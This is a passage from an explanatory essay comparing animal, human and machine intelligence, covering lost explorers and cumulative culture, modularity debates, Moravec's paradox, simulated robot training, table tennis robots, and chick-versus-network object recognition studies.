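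Ruthenis replied that culture presupposes the ability he is describing. A new word or a rule of arithmetic is useless to a mind that can't plan with ideas it has just acquired. So an animal without general intelligence would gain nothing from inventing language, and saying that animals lack language is another way of saying that they lack the threshold ability. The critic saw no need to posit this ability, since it explains nothing further if language and culture already account for the gap.

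I think the critic's argument is stronger, because Ruthenis assumes the point in dispute. Using language requires some ability to act on what others say, but that doesn't show that the ability is all or nothing, or that only humans have it. Dogs act on a few words, so they seem to have a little of this ability. But the critic hasn't explained why language arose in only one species if others had the same capacities, and a modest difference in learning ability could be part of the explanation.

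### What would settle it?

The two men's theories make different predictions about an animal that learns how something works without being rewarded for it. Researchers could let chimpanzees watch the moving parts of a new puzzle box without food in it and without letting them touch it, then put food inside and see what each chimpanzee did first. If chimpanzees usually opened boxes with several unrelated mechanisms on the first attempt, Ruthenis's account of animals would be wrong. Consistent failure would support his account, provided the chimpanzees had been paying attention and their hands could work the mechanisms.

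Some existing experiments come close to this. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) describes how the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold the loop down with a foot, and repeat. Some ravens did this soon after first seeing the string, without long trial and error, and they didn't pull it up when it held a rock. In another experiment, pigeons that had separately learned to push a box and to peck at a model banana combined the two skills to reach a banana that was too high. Pigeons that had learned only one skill failed.

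Neither result is decisive. The meat gets closer with every pull, so a raven could be responding to its own progress rather than following a plan. But both results make it harder to say that animals learn only from the consequences of their actions.

The other test would be to study humans who grew up with little culture. If the critic is right, they should plan no better than their stock of ideas allows, while Ruthenis would expect them to work out a new game from a demonstration. Raising a child that way would be unethical. The closest cases are deaf adults who grew up without access to any sign language, though they still grew up among people and tools.

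Language models are a third possibility, because they learn from an enormous amount of human culture. Ruthenis thought in 2023 that the models of the time only fitted new details into patterns they already had, and he counted their lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence for this. But he concedes that an outside observer can hardly tell a weak general intelligence from a very large collection of special skills, and he allows for a delay between crossing the threshold and showing results. These concessions weaken his theory, because they make it difficult to say what behaviour, short of something spectacular, would count against it.

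### Europeans who starved among well-fed neighbours

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has looked at what happens when humans lose the right culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), a lecture named after his book, he asks how humans can live in an immense variety of habitats with few genetic adaptations to any one of them. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Henrich rejects the obvious explanation, that people are clever enough to work out how to live wherever they go.

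His evidence is a series of lost European explorers, the human counterpart of the lion in the Sahara. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Kay's review *The Secret of Our Success* (2018) lists his supplies, including food for years, fuel, desalinators and a good library. The ships became trapped in ice, and Franklin and his crew of more than 100 all died. Yet Inuit had lived comfortably in the same area for generations. An article by Holmes (2016), also called *The Secret of Our Success*, mentions that a nearby bay had a local name meaning "lots of fat". Holmes adds that the men were mostly young and healthy and had no children or old people to feed.

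Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861, and died on the way back at Cooper's Creek. According to Henrich, the stranded party couldn't fish or hunt, and lived on nardoo, a fern, and fish that local people gave them. Their companion John King survived because Aboriginal people took him in.

Nardoo shows why being clever may not help much. It contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the harm takes weeks to appear, so a hungry person who feels full after eating it has no reason to suspect it. Local methods of preparing it reduced the danger. Suppose a safe recipe has six steps, with four plausible ways to do each. There would be 4⁶ = 4,096 possible recipes, and trying a new one each week would take about 79 years. If each correct step made the food a little safer, and the cook could tell, 24 trials would be enough. But if only the whole recipe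 works, the cook, like Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, gets no sign that five correct steps are better than none.

A society can find such a recipe without anyone understanding it. Families that happen to prepare the food more safely stay healthier, others copy them, and the improvements accumulate over generations. Anthropologists call the result *cumulative culture*.

### How far do the explorers support Henrich?

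Genetic Literacy Project's *How culture shaped human evolution* quotes Henrich and two colleagues, who call these episodes the "lost European explorer experiment" and say that the explorers had "ample learning time". The episodes fall short of an experiment because nobody chose the cases at random, and an expedition that coped well in unfamiliar country would not have become famous for being lost. A count of every stranded party, including those that coped, would be much more informative.

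The deaths also have several possible causes, just as the lion's would. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, a teaching page based on Henrich's book, lists disease alongside the lack of food, water and shelter. Franklin's men may have been too ill to hunt by the time they needed to. Land that feeds a few Inuit families, who spread out and move with the game, could also easily fail to feed a hundred men arriving together, however well they hunted.

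There is another reason to doubt that the sailors had "ample learning time". While their stores lasted, they had little need to learn how to catch a seal through the ice, and when the stores ran out, they no longer had three years to practise. The orphaned lionesses of the Skeleton Coast could live on cormorants while they progressed to seals. This doesn't show that lions learn better than naval officers, because a seal asleep on a beach is a far easier target than one that surfaces for a few seconds at a hole in the ice, and hunting seals through the ice takes equipment that somebody has to know how to make.

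Even with these reservations, the cases are good evidence against the idea that a bright person can quickly work out how to live in any environment. They also weaken the Sahara test as an argument against the lion's general intelligence, because if dying in the desert proves that a lion lacks it, Wills's death at Cooper's Creek proves that he lacked it too.

These cases are weaker evidence against general intelligence in humans, because King adapted with help. So did the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters in Franklin's part of the Arctic from 1903 to 1905 and learned from the Inuit how to dress in furs and drive dog sledges. Learning from others still counts as learning, and a species whose members can pick up Arctic hunting, desert cooking and calculus from whoever knows them has a very broad ability, even if each member would be hopeless alone. The first people to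 enter the Arctic also managed with no one there to teach them, presumably by moving in small steps from places they already knew.

### Many mechanisms or one?

Evolutionary psychologists doubt that the human brain contains a general learner, or at least that one accounts for most human intelligence. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which finds solutions to new ones. A rice cooker that senses when the rice is done has dedicated intelligence, as does a zebra that keeps grazing near a lion if it detects signs that the lion has recently eaten. Male mice are another example. They kill unrelated pups, but mating starts a kind of internal timer that makes them stop shortly before their own pups could be born.

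Cosmides and Tooby think that humans have hundreds of programs like these, including ones for choosing mates, learning grammar and avoiding spoiled food. Their colleagues and critics call such programs *modules*, though not always in the same sense. *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program* (Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby, 2007) uses the word to mean only a mechanism organised to perform a particular function. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind with more dedicated programs can solve a wider range of problems, whereas the older view was that humans became intelligent by losing their instincts. William James would have agreed with Cosmides and Tooby, because he thought humans had more instincts than other animals.

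They accept that humans also improvise, and they regard this as a deep puzzle. Selection builds a mechanism by favouring it over many generations, so the problem it solves has to keep coming up, which a new problem by definition hasn't done. They tentatively suggest that improvisation came from bundling many programs together and adding what they call a *scope syntax*, which keeps track of where and when a piece of information holds. For example, "The berries by this river are safe" may be true here and false in the next valley. Someone who stored it as a general truth could be poisoned, while someone who marked it as local could use it and then discard it.

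Chiappe and MacDonald agree that a mind can't be a blank slate, because without built-in aims it couldn't tell which of its possible actions mattered. But they think evolved motives are enough to provide these aims. A hungry child has a problem, and can tell it is solved when the hunger stops. Hunger doesn't determine the solution, so the child can cry for its mother, copy a sibling or climb on a chair to reach the biscuits. Once an animal has motives like this, selection can favour any mechanism that satisfies them, however general.

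They also argue that novelty can shape evolution. Unfamiliar conditions arrived repeatedly during the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which our species evolved, even if particular problems may not have recurred. European pollen records show forest giving way to cold steppe and back again many times, sometimes within decades. New problems also usually share features with old ones. Almost every problem an animal has faced involves relations such as cause and effect or part and whole, so selection could favour a mechanism for handling them in general.

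Chiappe and MacDonald's evidence for such mechanisms comes mostly from working memory, the ability to hold and manage several pieces of information at once. In one study, working memory correlated with reasoning at 0.8 to 0.9. Children pick up speech without lessons, but most need years of effort to learn to read. Reading is too recent to have its own module, and reading ability correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7. General intelligence also matters most when someone begins to learn a skill, and less once practice has made the skill automatic.

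These correlations, like those behind *g* in animals, could arise even if each ability depended on separate machinery. Brain damage provides better evidence. Patients with injuries to the frontal lobes scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems than healthy people with the same level of acquired knowledge. Some understood an instruction perfectly but failed to act on it. Damage to one region thus spares much of what a person knows but impairs their ability to use that knowledge in new ways. This is hard to explain if the mind is only a collection of programs for old problems.

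It doesn't refute Cosmides and Tooby, because they never claimed that the bundle of inherited programs was enough. Their scope syntax, which can label information about berries, rivals and tools, is itself a fairly general mechanism, as their critics point out. Both sides therefore agree that humans inherit a great deal and also improvise, but they disagree about how much of daily life depends on improvising. The agreement matters more for the lion argument. If even human general intelligence rests on a large stock of inherited programs, the lion's instincts can't disqualify it from being generally intelligent.

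### Is a chess champion bad at chess?

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They think people consider their own intelligence general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever. Ordinary computers now beat him easily, and writing a program that does so isn't particularly hard. So in their view Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess.

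This shows that evolution didn't optimise the brain for chess, which nobody disputes, but not that human ability is narrow. Generality depends on how many kinds of thing a learner can become competent at, and humans have learned chess, chemistry and plumbing without having evolved for any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement uses the same fact about chess to make the more modest point that human intelligence isn't *universal*, meaning that it can't learn everything that is physically possible.

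Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised much the same objection in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that with the resources people have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

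That is true, but it may not matter. A 2014 online essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, observed that humans would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program chosen at random would do. A commenter replied that nothing else with limited computing power could predict it either. If every possible mind fails a test, the test can't show how a human differs from a lion.

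Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the *No Free Lunch* theorem, a 1997 result that no method of learning or search does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose food appears on the left or the right each day, and an animal that has seen two days must guess the third. Whatever happened on the first two days, the third could go either way, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight possible three-day sequences.

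But the average gives equal weight to worlds with no pattern. If food always stays on one side, only two of the eight sequences occur, and "same as before" is right every time. An animal needs a method that suits the regularities of its world, and one method can suit a huge variety of problems if they share those regularities. The theorem rules out a learner that excels in every conceivable world, but it doesn't settle how general a learner could be in ours.

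Their practical argument for specialists is better. A system that must do many things divides its resources, and training on one task can harm performance on another. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. The 2014 essay gives a numerical version. Suppose a mind's power is its social, spatial and scientific abilities multiplied together. Minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) then have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three are equally hard to build, the most lopsided mind is the best one to build. If some are harder to build than others, the balanced mind could be the better choice. Nobody knows how hard each kind really is to build, so this is an engineering question that a theorem can't settle.

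Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as the goal of AI research. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

That is close to what many people already mean by general intelligence, including the definition used here. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal most resembles Chollet's and that they object to the word "general". They think the word matters because it encourages researchers to copy humans. Perhaps it does, but a poor choice of target wouldn't make the human ability to adapt any less broad. They also don't define "useful", although its meaning determines how far the system has to go beyond what humans can do.

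Measuring adaptability by speed also rewards inherited skill. The Born Hunter, the imaginary cat that inherits most of its technique, would reach full skill on the savanna almost immediately, so by speed alone it would look like the more adaptable cat. Chollet's ratio avoids this by counting priors, and a measure of adaptability for machines would have to do something similar.

### Generality by degrees

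Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. Ruthenis instead believes in a threshold, and he presented that belief as the basis for a group of views that includes theirs. Their supplement compares Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with the methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. With some changes, those methods also played record-breaking chess and did very well at Atari video games. They still couldn't fetch milk from a shop, but they were more general than Deep Blue.

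They acknowledge that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Roughly, one mind is more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they don't know how to count environments or measure how challenging each one is. The same difficulty arose with the savanna, which could be counted as one environment or as thousands. Legg and Hutter's formula does assign every environment a weight, but it gives a lion's whole world almost no weight.

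Without a theory, they suggest asking how much something learns rather than how much it knows. They illustrate one kind of learning with two people new to a town. Alice memorises each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town. Beth's advantage grows with the size of the town. To travel between any two of 20 places, Alice needs to memorise 190 routes. A new shop adds 20 more, while Beth only has to mark it on her map.

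If Stander is right about the mental maps of desert lions, a lion already learns its territory more like Beth than like Alice. Beth could also use what she knows to plan another town's streets, and nothing lions do suggests they could do the equivalent. But most people in Beth's town have never planned a street either, and those who have usually went to college first.

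## Can machines acquire the sensorimotor skills of animals?

Tasks that most people find easy, such as walking down a street, were long harder to automate than tasks they find difficult, such as planning a town's streets. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to make one see and move about as well as a one-year-old. If this pattern, known as *Moravec's paradox*, still holds, then a lion's ability to stalk prey, dismissed as mere instinct in the lion argument, is harder to engineer than much of what universities teach.

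### Moravec's explanation

Moravec thought that evolution explained the pattern:

1. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.
2. The old skills work so well that people use them without effort or awareness, and therefore underestimate them.
3. So a skill that feels effortless should be hard to reproduce in a machine, while one that feels difficult, such as algebra, may be quite simple.

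Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". In his later essay *The Universal Robot*, he compared the abilities of computers and people. William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand to 707 digits, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, but he thought people were far ahead in perception and movement.

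Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't pick out each cat in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts both the paradox and the evolutionary explanation for it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has ever tested it, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Suppose that, of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400, how easy a task is for people doesn't predict how easy it is for machines. But researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both and give up on those that are hard for both, which leaves only the 200 tasks on which people and machines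 differ.

This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law. It's less convincing as an account of the history, because researchers badly wanted machines that could walk and see, and for decades they made slow progress. They didn't pick those skills as obscure examples to prove a point. Whether Moravec's explanation is right depends partly on how progress later sped up.

### How a robot learns to walk

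Engineers once wrote walking programs largely by hand. Many now use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Most of the practice takes place in a simulation:

1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, including its masses, joints and motors, and a simulated floor.
2. A small neural network receives the robot's tilt, its joint angles and speeds, its last action, and the speed at which it should walk. Perhaps 50 times a second, it outputs a target angle for each joint.
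3. Each motor pulls its joint towards the target like a damped spring: torque = k × (target angle − actual angle) − d × joint speed. The constants k and d set the stiffness and the damping.
4. The robot earns reward for moving at the requested speed and loses some for jerky or wasteful movement. A fall ends the attempt.
5. Thousands of simulated copies try slightly different movements at once. After each round, the training program makes the movements that did better than expected a little more likely.
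6. Once the simulated robot walks well, engineers freeze the network and copy it into the real machine.

The last step tends to go wrong because no simulation is exact. For example, a foot slips when it pushes sideways with more than μ times the force pressing it down, where μ depends on the floor. If every simulated floor has μ = 0.8, a controller can safely push sideways with 0.75 times the downward force, and it may learn to do so because this lets it walk faster. It will then slip on a real floor with μ = 0.6.

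Engineers can prevent this by varying the physics during training, which they call *domain randomisation*. If μ ranges evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, a controller that always pushes at 0.75 will slip in 58% of its training simulations. It has to learn to tread more gently everywhere or to detect a slipping foot and adjust. Engineers can also vary the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors, and shove it at random. The resulting gait is usually slower than the best one for any given floor, but it's much more likely to work on a real floor.

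The networks can be surprisingly small. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to play table tennis. Its controller turns 130 numbers into target angles for 29 joints. Based on the layer sizes they give, the controller has about 235,000 parameters, fewer than the network Shuvaev and colleagues used to read handwritten digits.

### From pictures and instructions to movements

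A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images and an instruction in words, so it can respond to a request to fetch a cup, which a walking controller can't. Its developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, which can recognise a cup and match it to the word. People then steer robots through tasks by remote control, and the developers train the network to predict the person's next action from the camera images and the instruction.

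When somebody gives the finished model an instruction, it does the following:

1. It cuts the camera image into small patches and turns each patch, and each word of the instruction, into a list of numbers.
2. It processes these lists together, so that the word "cup" can affect which patches matter.
3. It outputs a short series of movements, such as how far the hand should move in each direction and whether the gripper should close.
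4. A faster controller carries out the movements while the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

Some models produce movements the same way they produce words. For example, if a robot's hand can move up to 10 cm to either side in one step, the developers might divide that 20 cm range into 256 parts of about 0.8 mm each and treat each part as a word. The model then chooses a movement as it would choose the next word of a sentence.

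When a robot learns by imitation, small errors add up. If its hand is slightly misplaced, the model receives an image unlike any in the demonstrations, so the next movement is likely to be worse. As with the project of 100 obstacles, even rare mistakes will usually ruin a long task if the model can't recover from them. Developers therefore also collect demonstrations of people recovering from mistakes, or let the robot practise on its own.

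Remote control also gives a robot training data that include the commands that produced each movement, which no animal can get by watching another. A lion cub can see its mother seize a zebra, but it can't record the equivalent commands that her brain sent to her muscles.

### A robot that beats professionals at table tennis

A fast sport is a demanding test of a robot's movement because the opponent tries to create situations it can't handle. The best results so far are from Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI. In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals under the sport's official rules, with licensed umpires. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Walia (2026) in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. *Nature* published the results a year after the matches.

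| Date | Opponents | Matches won by Ace | Games won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 5 elite players | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| April 2025 | 2 professionals | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| December 2025 | 2 elite players and 2 professionals | 3 of 4 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 9 professionals | 8 of 9 | – |

SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports the game counts and the December matches. The spring figure comes from *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026), by Ace's own developers, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, so it is weaker evidence than the *Nature* results. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist once ranked fifth in the world, was one of the players who lost. She thought Ace would rank in the top 10 among women and around 50th among men.

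Ace learned in simulation, so Mukai and colleagues put much of their effort into making the simulation accurate. They measured how each joint responded to commands, including delays of a few thousandths of a second, and built those responses into the simulated robot. By their estimate, the simulated racket was within 0.06 cm of the real one on average, and its angle was off by about 0.05 degrees. The controllers could then play real matches without first practising on the real arm.

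Ace, however, is an arm with six joints on a base that slides along two axes, so it doesn't have to keep itself upright. The whole machine is about as big as the table. Humanoid robots have a harder task, since every swing of the racket disturbs their balance. *HITTER* (2025) describes one that returned 24 of 26 balls thrown to it and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. It also returned some smashes, with 0.42 seconds between the person's stroke and its own.

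Dong and colleagues went further by teaching their humanoid where to aim as well as how to hit. The robot first learned to send simulated balls to a requested spot on the table. It then practised against a simulated copy of itself, so that it faced the kinds of balls a real rally would produce. Finally, the researchers froze these motor skills and trained a separate network to choose the target for each stroke.

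Because the motor skills were frozen, any later improvement had to come from better choices. In simulation, the trained strategy won 89% of points against an opponent that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that always aimed away from the other player. The real robot then completed 11-point games against a recreational player, much weaker opposition than Ace faced.

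Robots have also become better at running. Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) mentions that robots outran people in a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026, and according to SlashGear a humanoid beat the human record time. These are news reports rather than published trials, and a road race is little evidence of how a robot would cope with rocks or mud. Still, it no longer makes sense to say that machines can't walk.

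### Which animal skills are still missing?

Unlike a lion, which has its own eyes, ears and nose, most of the table tennis robots relied on equipment around the court. Ace used nine cameras to follow the ball and three more to measure its spin, while Dong's humanoid used an external ball tracker and a motion-capture system to locate its opponent. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots that played table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had no onboard vision and relied on ten cameras around the table. External equipment isn't always necessary, since Dong and colleagues list an earlier humanoid, SMASH, that used onboard vision.

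Ace also doesn't need a hand. A holder grips the racket, and the robot serves by tossing the ball from a small cup that an automatic feeder fills. This design suits table tennis, but it leaves out much of what a raccoon or a monkey does with its paws. Handling objects depends heavily on touch, and a ball in flight is far simpler to simulate than a sock or a struggling fish.

The largest difference may be that an animal uses one body for many different tasks. The same lioness creeps through grass, sprints, wrestles a zebra to the ground, carries a cub in her jaws without hurting it, and finds her own food. None of the machines described here does more than a small part of that, and people repair and recharge all of them.

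Moravec's observation therefore looks partly out of date, and his explanation was probably never precise enough. If skills that evolved earlier were always harder to engineer, running should be harder than fine work with the hands, because animals ran long before any of them had hands, yet running seems to have been easier to achieve in robots. A better predictor might be whether engineers can simulate the task accurately and score it automatically. Chess is trivial to simulate, and table tennis is manageable, because a ball's flight follows a few equations and the rules decide who won. A hunt would be harder, because the simulation would have to model wet grass, soft flesh and the zebra's behavior realistically.

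Evolution may still help explain why people misjudge how hard these tasks are. A person doesn't notice the calculations involved in catching a ball, so watching someone catch one doesn't show how much an engineer has to build to make a machine that can do the same.

### What does a skill cost?

A foal walks within hours of birth, but a robot may need years of simulated practice. If 4,000 simulated robots practise at once, each at ten times normal speed, one hour of computing gives them a combined 40,000 hours of experience, or about four and a half years. Training on real machines is much slower. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) reports that one earlier table tennis robot needed about 50,000 interaction samples, and another about 1.5 million time steps.

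The comparison with the foal is partly unfair because the foal's ancestors have been walking on land for more than 300 million years, and those that walked badly tended to leave fewer descendants. The robot's network usually starts from random numbers. Comparing an untrained robot with a trained athlete is also unfair. An elite player who trains for 20 hours a week over ten years accumulates about 10,000 hours of practice, and could already balance, reach and follow a moving object before starting.

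Under Chollet's ratio, how efficient the robot looks depends on when we start counting its experience. If the "system" is the untrained network, the robot learns very slowly. If the system is the robot with its trained network already installed, the robot walks at its first attempt with no real-world experience, as a foal nearly does. The robot doesn't look intelligent by Chollet's measure either way, because it has had a lot of experience in the first case and starts with a large prior in the second.

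Practice is also safer in simulation than in the wild. A simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking anything, whereas a foal that falls in front of a lion may die. Shuvaev and colleagues' formula implied that inborn competence is more advantageous when mistakes are dangerous. Simulation removes the danger, so engineers can let a machine learn almost everything by trial and error and then copy what it learned to other machines.

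### Chicks and networks in the same bare room

Comparisons like these usually mix up how well a learner learns with what it had to learn from. The psychologist Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University separates the two by showing newborn chicks and neural networks the same things. Chicks are well suited to this because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that young rats, pigeons and monkeys need a caregiver, which they would also see and could learn from.

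In the original experiment, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with a screen at either end. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on an object like this, much as they would on their mother, and try to stay near it. In the second week, the screens showed the familiar shape and a new one from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which the chick had never seen.

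The chicks spent more time with the familiar shape, whether they saw it from the old viewpoint or a new one. They did this even when the unfamiliar shape was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they remembered.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. They moved a virtual agent around in it, recorded what the agent would see, and trained networks on these unlabeled images alone. They then froze each network and checked whether a simple classifier could use its output to tell the two shapes apart from a new angle. After 10,000 images, networks trained by five different methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

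Another method trained a network to give similar descriptions of images that came within about 0.3 seconds of each other, and different descriptions of images further apart in time. Two views in quick succession usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so the network gradually learns to describe the object similarly from every side.

The study also shows how built-in structure and learning can substitute for each other. The networks in the table below are *convolutional*, meaning they are built on the assumption that nearby points in an image are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in it. Adding layers builds in more of this structure.

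| Layers | Score before training | Gain from training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5% | 24.7 points | 77.2% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 28.8 points | 88.9% |
| 34 | 76.1% | 4.2 points | 80.3% |

The four-layer network learned by the time-based method and the other two by a different one, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. The 34-layer network could do much of the task before training and gained little from it. The 10-layer network started lower and ended higher. Pandey and colleagues also trained *vision transformers*, which are built without such assumptions about space, and these also matched or exceeded the chicks' performance. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) had used the same kind of comparison to challenge the belief that vision transformers need far more data than animals.

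The networks did not need more experience than the chicks had, at least for recognising one object. If a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it sees about 3 million images in its first week. The largest training set had 80,000 images, or roughly four hours' worth at that rate.

The classifier had more help than a chick gets, because the researchers labelled the shapes for it, usually in 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. When they labelled only one range, scores fell but stayed well above chance. They also ran a test without labels, in which the network reconstructed each image and was expected to make larger errors with the unfamiliar shape. It did in every case except the largest transformer. This is less impressive than it may sound, because with thousands of images even a small difference in error is statistically clear.

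More importantly, the chicks had to act. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes artificial agents that controlled their own movement in the same kind of chamber. The agents developed a preference for one object, rather like imprinting, but tended to recognise it only from familiar views, whereas almost all of the chicks recognised it from new ones. The two studies used different learning methods, so they are hard to compare directly, but together they suggest that the networks learned to see more easily than they learned to use what they saw.

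The chicks in these experiments hatch with eyes, legs and an urge to approach, but their vision also depends on the right kind of experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with visible surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey and colleagues cite other work in which chicks' object recognition broke down if the objects they grew up with moved too fast or too jerkily. Every natural environment contains solid objects that move smoothly, so chicks could evolve to learn this part of object recognition rather than be born with it.

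The nearest equivalent for movement is a "virtual rodent". Researchers trained a network to move a realistic simulated rat's body the way real rats had moved. *The embodied brain* (2026) reports that the network's activity predicted activity in two movement areas of real rats' brains. Perhaps there are only a few good ways to control a body of that shape, and both learning and evolution tend to find them. But the network copied movements that rats had already made, so the result doesn't show that a machine would have discovered them itself.

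### A cat, a squirrel and an elephant

A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all, which is close to the number of parameters in the largest language models when LeCun compared the two. According to Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he concluded that something "conceptually big" must be missing from the models, since they understood the physical world much less well than a cat does, despite their similar size.

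The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, replied that a synapse is far more complicated than a single number in a network. He also pointed out that "smart" covers many abilities, and that cats can't summarise the news. Another problem with counting is that how many numbers a skill needs may depend more on the skill than on how impressive it looks. Dong's controller, for example, coordinates a humanoid's feet, trunk and racket arm with about 235,000 numbers. LeCun's remarks date from 2023 and 2024 and were about language models, so the success of table tennis robots doesn't refute them, and no cat-like machine has refuted them either.

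Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top. He thinks animals learn from the results of their actions, while a language model learns to imitate what people have written and has no goal in the world against which its outputs can be checked.

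The squirrel is an awkward example for Sutton. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels buried nuts without having had a chance to learn how, so at least some of a squirrel's abilities come from evolution rather than from the results of its own actions. Sutton's description fits the robots better, since they learn from the consequences of their actions, though usually only until their networks are frozen.

*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from Stefanie Tellex's robotics laboratory at Brown University, also argues against treating fluent language as proof of intelligence. It accepts that language models have, by many measures, passed Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. But it calls them sophisticated "calculators" for words and concludes that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence.

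The elephant in the title supports only part of that conclusion. If elephants are intelligent, then intelligence doesn't require language, but it doesn't follow that something could use language as well as a person does without being intelligent. Someone who holds that view needs a separate argument, perhaps that a system can learn how people write about ice and mud without being able to walk on either. If intelligence is judged by generality, a language model that can't control a body and an elephant that can't use language both have large gaps in their range.

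Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks it's a mistake to put animals and language models on one scale. In *The space of minds*, he describes animal intelligence as a small region in a large space of possible minds. Evolution shaped animals to stay alive in a dangerous world full of rivals, which gave them strong drives for safety, status and reproduction. Language models learn mostly by imitating text, and are then trained with rewards for completing set tasks and pleasing users.

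He uses this to explain why a language model can be very good at one task and very bad at a similar one. An animal that fails at any important task may die, so evolution tends to leave few serious gaps in its abilities. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" faces no comparable consequence, and its developers may not notice the mistake.

That idea is useful, but it exaggerates how uniform animal abilities are. Lions fail in most hunts and survive to try again, and Garcia and Koelling's rats learned some lessons much better than others. Natural selection reduces failure at tasks that mattered to an animal's ancestors, so animals also have gaps in their abilities, mostly at tasks they seldom face in the wild. Karpathy's contrast is also less clear for robots, because a walking controller practises in a body and every fall ends its attempt.

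### Does training stand in for evolution?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Karpathy has described it as a crude substitute for evolution, since it gives the model a great deal of competence before anyone uses it. If he is right, the amount a model reads should be compared with the whole history of the species, so it is no objection that the model reads more than a person could in a lifetime.

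| | What changes | Where the experience comes from | Does learning continue afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes | The lives of ancestors | Yes, over generations |
| An animal's lifetime | Connections in one brain | The animal's own life | Yes |
| Pretraining of a language model | The network's weights | Text written by people | Usually not |
| Robot training in simulation | The network's weights | Practice by simulated copies | Usually not |

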